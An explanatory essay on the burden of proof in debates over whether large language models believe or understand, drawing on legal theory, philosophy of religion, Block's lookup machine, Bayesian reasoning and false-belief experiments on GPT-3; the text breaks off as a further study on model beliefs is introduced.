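# Who has to prove that an AI system believes or understands?

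## What does it mean to have the burden of proof about an AI system's mind?

A burden of proof is the obligation to give sufficient reason for a position before others have to accept it. Lawyers use the idea to settle who loses a case when the evidence is unclear. Philosophers have long used it in arguments about God, matter and free will, and it now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. People disagree about whether systems that converse fluently believe or understand anything, and about which side has to make its case first.

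Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she put a coin in a cup, turned the cup upside down over her bed and then carried the cup to the kitchen. She asks where the coin is. The chatbot replies that it is probably on the bed, because it would have fallen out there. The answer and the reason are both right. Does the system understand what happened to the coin?

An attributor says that an AI system has a cognitive property such as belief or understanding, a critic denies it, and someone who withholds judgement is neither. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* sides with the attributors, arguing that such systems fatally undermine the best-known argument against machine understanding. Harnad is a critic. In *Language writ large*, he says flatly that ChatGPT does not understand, though he adds that nobody understands how it can do what it does. People who withhold judgement can point to *Does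 AI Understand the World?*, which notes that scientists have no widely agreed test for telling real understanding from the appearance of it. The same piece still finds evidence of some understanding, so the lack of a test need not end the inquiry.

### What the two sides disagree about

The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. Researchers once tried to write down everything a machine would need to make sense of a story. As Quanta Magazine recounts, that proved futile, and they turned to networks that learn to predict words from vast amounts of writing. During training, the network assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. After very many such adjustments, the network can write by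 repeatedly picking a likely fragment and adding it to the text. Developers usually train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it converses and carries out tasks. Nobody writes in a rule about coins and cups. Attributors and critics can agree on this and still disagree about whether the result has beliefs.

Philosophers usually take a belief to be a state that represents the world as being some way, combines with goals to guide action, supports further conclusions, and ought to be revised in light of contrary evidence. Someone who believes that the coin is on the bed will look there if she wants it. Understanding is harder to define. It usually involves grasping what a sentence means or how the parts of a subject relate, and teachers check for it by asking students to explain ideas and apply them to new cases in ways that rote memory would not allow. A reader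 can understand a sentence without believing it. According to *Charting the landscape of machine understanding*, AI researchers have not agreed on one account of understanding, and anyone who claims that a machine understands needs to explain what that consists in and how to evaluate it. Without such an explanation, it is unclear what someone who makes the claim has to prove or what a critic is denying.

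Whether an AI system is conscious is a different question from whether it believes or understands. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. In 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had claimed that its dialogue model LaMDA had become sentient. Trott starts from that case in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* but sets aside what it is like to be a language model, if it is like anything, and asks whether such models understand language. Some philosophers hold that nothing can understand without being conscious, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument.

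### Behaviour and inner workings

A behavioural criterion tests for a cognitive property by looking only at what a system does. The familiar example is the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who exchange written messages with it cannot tell it from a human. People judge one another in a similar way in daily life, since nobody inspects a colleague's brain before deciding that she has understood the instructions. *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* bases a view of the mind on this habit. On that view, real understanding consists of attributions. People ascribe unobservable mental states to one another based on their behaviour, because doing so simplifies complicated biology and helps them predict what others will do.

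Critics tend to appeal to an internal necessary condition, a feature of a system's inner workings or history that they claim it must have to believe or understand. They might say that the system must have handled objects like coins, or that its words must have the right causal connection with things. The most famous argument of this kind is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle gave in 1980. As Nonzero summarises it, a machine could answer every question as a person would, pass the Turing test and still not understand.

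What each side must prove depends on whether it is claiming that a condition is necessary or sufficient for understanding. Something cannot occur without its necessary conditions, while a sufficient condition guarantees that it occurs. An ordinary fire needs oxygen, for example, but oxygen alone does not make a fire. Someone who offers a system's good answers as proof that it understands is treating behaviour as sufficient. They need not treat it as necessary, since a paralysed patient may understand every word and show nothing. A critic who objects that the system is missing some ingredient must show both that understanding requires the ingredient and that the system lacks it. If researchers then find the ingredient in the system, that objection fails, but the system still may not understand, because the ingredient could be necessary without being sufficient.

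### How courts use the idea

*You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994) uses an ordinary lawsuit to discuss Gaskins's theory of burdens. P has been injured and sues D, claiming that D's negligence caused the injury. According to Gaskins, the burden of proof compensates for uncertainty, because the court has to reach a decision even if nobody knows what happened.

P's burden has two parts. The burden of production is a duty to bring forward enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in P's favour. If P brings none, the judge can end the case before the jury considers it. The burden of persuasion means that P loses if the jurors still cannot decide after hearing everything. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convinced they must be. In a civil case like this one, it is usually enough that P's account is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable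 doubt. So two people can agree that the attributor has the burden of persuasion about the chatbot and still disagree about how convincing the evidence must be.

Courts need rules about the burden of proof because they must decide who wins. Most arguments about minds do not force a decision, and a philosopher can leave a question open for a lifetime. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports that scholars of argument therefore disagree about how far the legal rules fit ordinary disputes.

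### Whately, the teapot and the presumption of atheism

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop and logician, applied the legal idea of burden of proof to argument in general. His *Elements of Rhetoric* defines a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", in a much-quoted passage discussed in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2013). A view that has the presumption stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it, even if it is not the more probable one, and the burden lies with whoever disputes it. Whately gave this advantage to existing institutions, including the Church. In a new dispute, it is harder to say which view has the presumption, because people have long believed that machines do not think but have also long taken sensible answers as a sign that the speaker understands.

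A rival rule places the burden of proof on whoever makes the assertion. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) describes a dialogue by George Berkeley in which the two rules conflict. Hylas, who believes in matter, admits that he has no good reason for his belief but intends to keep it until someone gives him reasons against it. His opponent Philonous replies that whoever affirms a claim should have to prove it.

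The difficulty with Philonous's rule is that almost anyone can rephrase a denial as an affirmation. Flew (1972) makes this point in *The Presumption of Atheism* about the old legal maxim that the onus lies on the one who affirms. A debating society can affirm that God exists or affirm atheism, and the maxim does not settle which motion needs the proof. "The chatbot understands" and "the chatbot merely strings words together" are both affirmative sentences too. Flew therefore reads the maxim as a rule of debate, under which the side that proposes the motion must speak to it first. We then need a further principle to decide who proposes. Aijaz and colleagues reject the maxim as a general rule because a person who asserts something obvious usually owes no defence of it, and a person who believes something needs grounds for it even if she never says it aloud.

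Russell (1952), in *Is There a God?*, objected to believers who ask sceptics to disprove a doctrine. He imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could refute him, he wrote, but he would be talking nonsense if he concluded that nobody may doubt him. Russell (1956) returned to the teapot in a letter. He granted that he could not disprove the Olympian gods either, because proving non-existence is almost always impossible, but objected that no positive evidence supported any of them.

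Strictly, Russell's teapot shows only that a claim gains no support from not having been refuted. Most readers also believe, rightly, that there is no teapot, but they believe this because they know roughly where teapots come from and what people launch into space. The comparison fits AI imperfectly. Russell stipulated that his teapot leaves no visible trace, whereas someone who attributes belief or understanding to a chatbot can point to its answers, and the dispute is over how strongly those answers support the attribution. The teapot can also count against a critic who holds that real understanding requires an ingredient that no study of behaviour or inner workings could ever reveal, because that ingredient is as undetectable as the teapot.

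Flew wanted the debate about God to begin from a presumption of atheism, which the theist would have to defeat. He meant negative atheism, which is simply not being a theist, rather than positive atheism, which asserts that there is no God. On his view, the theist must first supply a concept of God that could apply to something, and then give sufficient reason to think that it does. He counted any sufficient reason as proof, so he did not require a deduction.

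Flew took the presumption of innocence as his model. A court that presumes innocence starts from a position that the prosecution can overturn, and often does. It does not assume that the defendant is in fact innocent, or it could never convict anyone. The presumption is the right starting point even when the defendant turns out to be guilty, as it was for George Joseph Smith, who had committed many murders. Flew also points out that officials who ask welfare applicants to show that they qualify are not supposing that the applicants are cheats. A researcher could likewise ask for positive evidence before crediting a chatbot with understanding, without believing that the chatbot lacks it.

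Adopting a presumption therefore means adopting a policy, which Flew thinks we should judge by its aims. Someone who cares more about convicting every guilty person than about sparing the innocent has reason to presume guilt. In theology he takes the aim to be knowledge, and since knowledge needs grounds, anyone who claims it must produce them. But positive atheists must produce grounds too, and if nobody has any, the policy is to suspend belief. *Rethinking the presumption of atheism* (2018) concludes that Flew's arguments fail, including the analogy with innocence. The analogy is weak in one respect because courts presume innocence largely to protect people from the harm of a wrongful conviction. Believing too readily that a chatbot understands about coins causes nobody comparable harm, unless something else depends on the belief.

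### Denial is a claim too

Flew's two senses of "atheist" matter for the three responses to the chatbot. "It does not understand" can seem like the cautious answer and is easily confused with "we cannot yet say". The standard vocabulary in philosophy of religion distinguishes denial from suspended judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* quotes William Rowe's definition of atheism as positive disbelief "rather than mere suspension of belief". Negative atheism requires so little that it includes people who have never considered the question, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

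Someone who has never thought about the chatbot doesn't have to argue for anything, but someone who takes a position on it does. Aijaz and colleagues point out that disbelieving a proposition means believing its negation, and that this belief needs evidence like any other. They apply the same reasoning to committed neutrality. Someone who insists that nobody should have a view is making a claim about the state of the evidence, and a critic or an attributor may fairly ask for its basis. The lack of an agreed test for understanding would be one such basis, though people often reach reasonable opinions without agreed tests.

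So if an attributor fails to show that a system understands, the critic has not thereby shown that it doesn't. Copan makes the parallel point about God in *The Presumptuousness of Atheism*. He is a Christian apologist with an interest in the outcome, but he cites the atheist Kai Nielsen, who agreed that refuting an argument for God leaves open whether God exists. Suppose someone shows that the coin puzzle is a poor test because similar puzzles are all over the internet. The attributor has lost a piece of evidence, but the system may still understand.

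Familiar dismissals of LLMs therefore need their own support. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, examine the claims that LLMs can only predict the next token (a fragment of text) and that they are "stochastic parrots", machines that recombine language without meaning anything by it. Gomes and Shyam argue that neither claim, on any plausible reading, implies a fundamental limit on cognition. If they are right, critics need a better argument. Anyone who says an LLM understands still needs an argument too, because a weak case against understanding is not evidence for it.

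Missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim. We are confident that dinosaurs are extinct partly because somebody would have noticed by now if any had survived. The strength of such an argument depends on how good the search was. To argue this way that an LLM doesn't understand, a critic would first have to say what evidence understanding would produce and show that competent people had looked for it in the right place.

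### Should one side ever carry more?

Dare and Kingsbury think philosophers have generalised about the burden of proof from unusual cases. In a formal debate, even a weak argument stands until the other team rebuts it, because the adjudicator is comparing performances. Courts care about other things besides truth. A New Zealand judge dismissed a charge of cannabis possession against Chris Fowlie because the search was unreasonable, even though the police had found the drug in his pocket. Concern for safety can also place the burden on one side. If Tim offers a handyman his own ladder for cleaning the gutters, Tim has to show that the ladder is sound, because a fall matters far more than a blocked gutter. Dare and Kingsbury argue that where the aim is truth, the burden normally falls on everyone alike.

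Dare and Kingsbury use the stomach ulcer as a cautionary tale. In the early 1980s doctors blamed excess acid. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting a link with a bacterium in 1983, the profession kept its default view, and the US National Institutes of Health accepted antibiotics as the standard treatment only in 1994. Dare and Kingsbury concede that the example is imperfect, because the older drugs worked and were safe while the antibiotics had side effects. They also explain why people often feel that newcomers must prove more. Defenders of an established theory have to meet the same standard, but they can do so with less effort because they can point to work that others have already done.

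Aijaz and colleagues accept most of this but still hold that uneven burdens are everywhere, because they think the phrase "burden of proof" covers two things. An attitudinal burden is a requirement to have sufficient evidence for what one thinks. A dialectical burden is a requirement to supply that evidence to a shared inquiry. They compare the two burdens to those of a foreign visitor, who must have a visa throughout her stay but must show it only at certain moments. Supplying evidence can discharge a dialectical burden or shift it to the other party, but nobody can shift an attitudinal burden, because a person still needs the evidence after she has it.

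Attitudinal burdens, they argue, are uneven only when an inquiry serves some purpose beyond truth and one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The handyman needs good evidence that the ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he needs no evidence to stay on the ground. Without that evidence he should not climb, though he should not conclude that the ladder is dangerous either. For a driver who comes to an unexpected fork in the road, a wrong turn is equally bad in either direction, so she should require equally strong evidence for going left or right. Someone who is simply curious is like the driver, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount.

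Dialectical burdens are often uneven even among people who want nothing but the truth, since time is short and nobody can check everything. Aijaz and colleagues describe three kinds of case:

- A stranger says that his name is Chris. He is very likely right, and anyone who doubts him should say why.
- A laboratory announces cold fusion. The claim is so improbable on its face that the laboratory should defend it before others spend effort on refuting it.
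- A taxpayer has her own records and the tax office does not. It is quicker for her to show them than for the office to reconstruct her income.

These are rules of thumb, and the paper gives exceptions. Whoever spreads a wild rumour would normally have the burden of proof, but the rumour may deserve a prompt rebuttal because people are quick to believe such things.

If the question is only whether the chatbot understands, the attributor and the critic need evidence of equal quality. Who should make their case first depends on the setting. It will be the attributor among people who think machine understanding is as improbable as cold fusion, but it may be the critic in a conversation where everyone already talks of the system as understanding. If only the company can examine a model's inner workings, it is in roughly the same position as the taxpayer, whichever side it takes.

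Any rule seems unlikely to settle the matter more firmly. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) looks to law for a way to assign burdens in philosophical disputes. He considers rules based on the form of a claim, on degree of belief and on consequences, and concludes that none of them helps on close inspection. Most candidate rules are of these three kinds. Philonous's rule is based on the form of a claim, and the case of the ladder depends on consequences.

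### A starting probability and a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, given everything one knows. It has some starting value, which new evidence raises or lowers. Accepting the claim requires *p* to pass a threshold, which depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose that accepting the claim when it is false does harm *C*, and failing to accept it when it is true does harm *B*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C* from accepting and *p* × *B* from not accepting, so accepting has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

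For the driver at the fork, the two errors are equally bad, so the threshold is one half. Dare and Kingsbury quote the old saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail. Taken literally, this makes *C* a hundred times *B*, so a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. The handyman, who would be risking his life to clean a gutter, might want an even higher threshold.

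The three responses all fit into the same scheme. Suppose that a careful person will neither assert nor deny anything with less than 90 per cent confidence. She says that the chatbot understands if *p* is above 0.9, says that it does not if *p* is below 0.1, and withholds judgement in between. At *p* = 0.3, neither the attributor nor the critic has persuaded her.

A critic who demands extraordinary evidence that a machine understands may mean that machine understanding was very improbable to begin with, or that wrongly accepting it would be a grave mistake and so the threshold for accepting it should be high. Answering the first claim requires background knowledge about what sorts of things understand and why, while answering the second requires an argument about harm.

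Legal scholars have found that a bare probability threshold gives odd results. If P must prove two independent points and shows each to be 70 per cent likely, the chance that both are true is only 49 per cent, so P seems to win on each point and lose the case. A theorist who thinks that understanding has several separate requirements faces the same problem. Or suppose that a bus injures someone on a road where one company runs 80 per cent of the buses. Few people think that the percentage alone should make that company liable, although it is well above one half. Two proposals keep probability but deny that passing a single threshold is enough. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* redefines the burden as a ratio between the probabilities of the two sides' stories. Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, would have a court convict only when it is rational to believe that the defendant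 is guilty, and he borrows a theory on which, roughly, a rational belief has to stay probable as further compatible information comes in.

The scheme also doesn't specify who should do the work. Two people may agree on *p* and on the threshold and still argue about which of them should run the next experiment, which is a dispute about dialectical burdens. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the burden shifts only when the support for a view reaches some standard that matters for belief or action, so not every small change in *p* shifts it.

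Flew's first requirement, a concept that could apply to something, also matters for probabilities, because a probability has to be the probability of a definite claim. Suppose one person takes "understands" to mean that the chatbot can draw the right conclusions about coins, and puts the chance that it understands at 0.9. Another takes the word to mean that the chatbot has some acquaintance with coins themselves, and puts the chance at 0.1. They may not disagree about the chatbot, and more evidence about its answers will not bring their numbers together.

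## How much does behaviour show about belief and understanding?

The chatbot's correct answer about the coin can support the attributor in two ways. Some people think understanding consists in behaving a certain way, so a system that could always answer like someone who understands does understand. Others treat good answers as evidence of understanding, as a rash is evidence of measles but not the disease itself. A single exception, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute the first view, but good answers can still be evidence of understanding if exceptions are rare.

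### Turing, Dennett and the predictive view

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test he called the imitation game. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from a person after five minutes of questioning. He answered the objection that a machine might converse well without really thinking by saying that nobody can be sure other people think either, and that we politely assume they do. The philosopher Ned Block notes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that Turing was willing to treat passing the test as a sufficient condition for thinking, but not a necessary one, so something could think and still fail.

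Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, held that anything has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking what he called the intentional stance. This means treating the system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. For example, hardly anyone can predict a chess program's next move from its voltages or its code, but a player can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win and can see that the queen is undefended. For Dennett, there is no deeper fact about whether the system has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026) call this view interpretationism in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

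Pragmatists set a lower standard, on which we may attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict things we would otherwise miss. If we say the chatbot believes the coin is on the bed, we should expect it to send the user to the bedroom if she wants the coin back, and to suggest the washing machine if she adds that someone has since taken the sheets away. If it does neither, the attribution has not helped. The same standard explains why few people seriously credit a thermostat with beliefs about the temperature, since we can already predict everything it will do from the rule that it switches on below 18 degrees.

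### A machine that looks up its answers

Block set out to show that no behaviour, however good, is sufficient for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all rather than being cleverer than someone else. He first put the behavioural view in its best form by removing the human judge, who may be prejudiced against a machine with an odd style or may be too easily fooled. In the 1960s, for example, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The definition Block attacked therefore makes intelligence the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever a judge might think. He included the word "capacity" so that people who are paralysed or unwilling to talk would still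 count as intelligent.

Block then described a machine that has this capacity. English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite too. Imagine that a very large team, with a very large grant, lists every such conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team writes what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list and works like this:

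1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. The two carry on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine would solve the coin puzzle because somebody on the team had already written down the solution. If it made a good pun, one of the programmers would have thought of it first. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only passes each one's moves to the other. We stop admiring the man's chess when we find out how he does it, even though every move was good.

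Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but he rules out only one way of producing sensible replies. In his view, an intelligent being need not work as we do. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films that we enjoyed, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because they process information differently.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block starts from an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that this does not matter, because a merely conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. He also suggests ways to shrink the machine's store. It could keep only one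 copy of shared openings, or use Basic English, which has 850 words. It could also combine a smaller store with tricks like ELIZA's, since it need do no better than ordinary people, who get bored and misread things. He admits that these measures only delay the point at which the numbers become unmanageable.

A defender of the behavioural view could add to the definition a requirement that the system reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new requirement is about how the system works inside.

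His argument succeeds against the definition, but it is much weaker against someone who treats conversation as evidence. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store anything like the 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations in his calculation. So when an LLM replies sensibly to remarks that nobody anticipated, it must be using a more compact method than looking up whole conversations, though that method could still be a large collection of tricks.

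### From an answer to a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) conclude from ChatGPT's behaviour that it is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from observations any user might make, such as that ChatGPT understood a question about the capital of France and told us it is Paris, or that it acknowledged its mistake when we pointed out that it had named the wrong author for a book. They think inquiry should begin with such observations, before any theory of mind or study of the network's computations.

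Their other premise is a set of links between mental states:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine.
- Whatever can be relied on to answer many different questions about a subject correctly has some knowledge of that subject, and whatever knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers a question performs an action. Whatever acts has intentions, and whatever has intentions has goals.
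- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

One right answer about the coin would not be enough to show knowledge, because the link from answers to knowledge requires reliable answers to a variety of questions. But suppose the chatbot also says that a lid would have kept the coin in the cup, and gets many similar cases right. By these links, it knows something about how loose objects behave and believes that the coin fell on the bed. The chatbot performed an action when it told the user this, so it must have had some intention, such as answering her question.

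Cappelen and Dever call these links reasonable transitions, which strong contrary evidence could block, and they ask anyone who rejects them to give a reason. They imagine a man called Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows what the capital is. If Adam refused to treat anyone's answers as evidence of knowledge, he would have to say that teachers can't use exams to find out what their students know. If he refuses only for machines, he needs to explain the difference. Many critics try to explain it by naming something that LLMs lack, and Cappelen and Dever reply to eight such proposals.

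Cappelen and Dever claim only that linguistic behaviour is strong evidence of mental states. They deny that their argument is a simple kind of functionalism, as some readers thought. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role in linking inputs, other mental states and behaviour. A functionalist defines belief by that role, so an imaginary system that plays the role but believes nothing is a potential counterexample to her view. Evidence can be strong even if it sometimes misleads. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer. We already know that he might be innocent, so pointing this out gives us no new reason for doubt. They think thought experiments like Block's and the Chinese Room show only that the evidence could mislead us.

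If Jones is found standing over a body with a knife, the evidence against him is strong because innocent people are rarely found in that position. In an operating theatre, the same sight would arouse no suspicion. Likewise, good conversation is strong evidence of understanding only if things without understanding rarely converse well. Cappelen and Dever think they hardly ever do, because people are excellent at detecting minds. If pressed, they would put our reliability at well over 99 per cent, since we almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinking thing or a person for a mindless one. They say ELIZA fooled people only briefly. A vice-president who did not know he was typing to the program called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences. Many people have now talked to LLMs at length and judged that the systems say and believe things. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should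 accept this judgement unless there is evidence against it.

The 99 per cent figure is hard to apply to chatbots. Refrigerators do not talk, and until recently nearly everything that could hold a long and sensible conversation was a human being, so people could have built up this excellent record just by recognising human beings. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this, and reply that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But someone who accepts that an alien in a film has thoughts is following the story, and nothing ever shows her to be right or wrong. The relevant record is how well we judge things that converse fluently and understand nothing, and both sides would agree on hardly any examples of these apart from simple programs like ELIZA.

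### "Prove me wrong"

In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* (February 2026), the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argues that AI systems give all the signs of being intelligent, so anyone who says they are not, because they do not understand, has to prove it. One of his examples is translating a sentence that means "he sees her" into English. Chatbots get both pronouns right, and when he asked three of them to explain the choice, he thinks they did it better than many native speakers would. He grants that these signs are not proof. He offers the intelligence of AI as a scientific hypothesis and invites critics to refute it with a clear experiment in which people succeed and AI tools fail.

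That demand is reasonable when someone claims there is a task chatbots cannot do. It does not answer Block's objection, because his machine would pass every conversational test of this kind and still have no intelligence. A critic who objects to how a system arrives at its answers may not be predicting any difference in performance. Meyer also says that individual mistakes prove nothing, since Voltaire ridiculed the idea that fossils are the remains of ancient animals and Newton risked his sight by putting a needle in his eye. Meyer would therefore have to explain how failing his experiment differs from making a mistake, perhaps by requiring the failure to be systematic. The hypothesis that AI systems are intelligent gains support when they pass tests they would probably have failed if they were not intelligent. As with Russell's teapot, the mere fact that nobody has refuted the hypothesis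 does not support it.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a related argument in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. General intelligence is not the same as understanding, but this argument also infers a mental capacity from performance. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they prefer a series of increasingly demanding kinds of evidence to any single test. The series starts with basic literacy and adequate conversation, then moves to gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. It ends with revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. The four researchers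 hold that leading LLMs already meet every requirement except the breakthroughs.

The four researchers start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser objects that this definition is circular if a task is called cognitive because it takes intelligence, as is often the case. The researchers can avoid the circularity by listing the tasks, and they do mention mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Anyone can check whether a system solves equations without first deciding whether it is intelligent.

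A list of tasks is still open to Feser's complaint that the definition is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite is yellow too. Feser argues that a mere simulation of intelligence could likewise satisfy the researchers' definition. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly denies that success on tasks, however impressive, is sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

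Feser also claims that we already know AI only simulates intelligence, because computers are designed to do nothing else. He compares AI to the magicians Penn and Teller, whose tricks, however convincing, cannot be real magic because their methods are the wrong kind. This claim needs as much support as the one he attacks. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand cannot make a coin vanish, but the two sides dispute whether a trained network's methods can produce understanding.

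His gold example is more helpful. Yellow colour is weak evidence of gold because pyrite is also yellow, and a miner learns much more from a test that pyrite usually fails.

### What a passed test is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate the same reasoning. A researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent probability that a system understands how everyday objects move. She gives it a test that systems with this understanding pass 90 per cent of the time. To know how much a pass should raise her estimate, she also needs to know how often imitators (systems that give similar answers without understanding) pass.

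Suppose that imitators pass 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 systems like this one, she would expect 20 to understand and 18 of those to pass. Of the 80 imitators, 48 would pass as well. So 18 of the 66 systems that pass would understand, and her probability should rise only from 0.2 to about 0.27. If imitators pass just 10 per cent of the time, 8 of them get through, and the probability rises to 18/26, or about 0.69. In general, if imitators pass at a rate *q*, the probability after a pass is

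(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *q*).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. For a pass, it is 0.9 divided by *q*.

| How often imitators pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after one pass | After two independent passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
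| 10% | 9 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Two independent passes on the harder test would satisfy someone who wants 90 per cent confidence before asserting anything. But passes are often not independent, because an imitator that solves one coin puzzle because similar puzzles are common online will probably solve the next one for the same reason. The second pass then adds very little evidence.

Failures are also evidence about understanding. In this example, a single failure lowers the probability that the system understands from 0.2 to 0.06 or less, because systems that understand seldom fail. Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities, and point out that children give bizarre answers and plainly have minds. They are right that a mistake does not prove that understanding is absent, but it still lowers the probability unless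 those who understand make such mistakes about as often as imitators do.

Block's machine would pass every time, but nothing like it exists, so it hardly affects how often imitators pass in practice. Imitators that ordinary training could produce are a more serious worry. For example, a network might learn word patterns that happen to go with right answers. Researchers can't directly measure how often such imitators pass without first agreeing which systems are imitators, but they can design tests that systems relying on the most likely shortcuts would fail.

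### Where does Sean think the book is?

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, tested GPT-3, which is now several generations old, on the false-belief task. Psychologists use this task to find out whether children can keep track of what someone else believes. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while Sean watches or while he is out of the room. The story then breaks off mid-sentence, with either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". If Sean was out of the room, the right ending is "box".

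The researchers wrote 12 stories and made 16 versions of each, for a total of 192 passages. They wrote the stories themselves so that the stories could not have been in GPT-3's training data. They mentioned both places equally often and varied which came first and which came last, so a model could not beat chance by, for example, always choosing the place mentioned last. They compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two possible endings.

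GPT-3 favoured the right place in 74.5 per cent of the passages, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Human participants scored 82.7 per cent, but that figure covers only 613 of the 1,156 people who took part online. Most of the others had failed simple questions about where the book really was. Without these exclusions, people who named one of the two places were right 73.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3. However, the researchers had fixed the exclusion rules in advance, and they think the higher figure better reflects what attentive readers can do. Whether Sean had seen the book being moved also affected people's answers more strongly than GPT-3's probabilities could explain.

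GPT-3 leaned towards the original place when the last sentence began "Sean thinks". The researchers took this as a sign that the statistics of language link such phrases with false beliefs. An imitator could exploit such a pattern, but the pattern cannot explain the whole result, because GPT-3 also responded to whether Sean had been watching with both versions of the last sentence.

Trott and colleagues describe two opposed ways to interpret a system's success on tests of whether it tracks beliefs. The first, which they call the duck test, is that a system that behaves as if it tracks beliefs probably does, and that we should accept the same evidence from a machine as from an infant or an ape. The second, which they call axiomatic rejection, is that an LLM cannot have this ability because of what it is, so its success shows that the test is faulty. Someone who takes the second position has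 decided in advance that no behaviour could count as evidence, so they must defend it on other grounds.

Trott and colleagues also discuss an intermediate reading, which they find in the work of the psychologist Tomer Ullman. On this reading, the test may be good for people but bad for LLMs, if the two pass it by different processes. That fits the illustrative numbers, since a pass is stronger evidence in a group that contains few imitators. The researchers endorse none of these readings, but suggest it would make sense to credit an LLM with the ability if it succeeded in a wide range of experiments, as long as we would do the same for people. Even then, the experiments would show that the LLM can work out what Sean believes, but would not directly show that it has beliefs of its own.

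### Do a model's stated beliefs predict its decisions?

Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behaviour. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, the same degree of belief should show in all its answers and decisions about her. They represented that degree of belief as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 and asked whether one such number per case could predict many different outputs.

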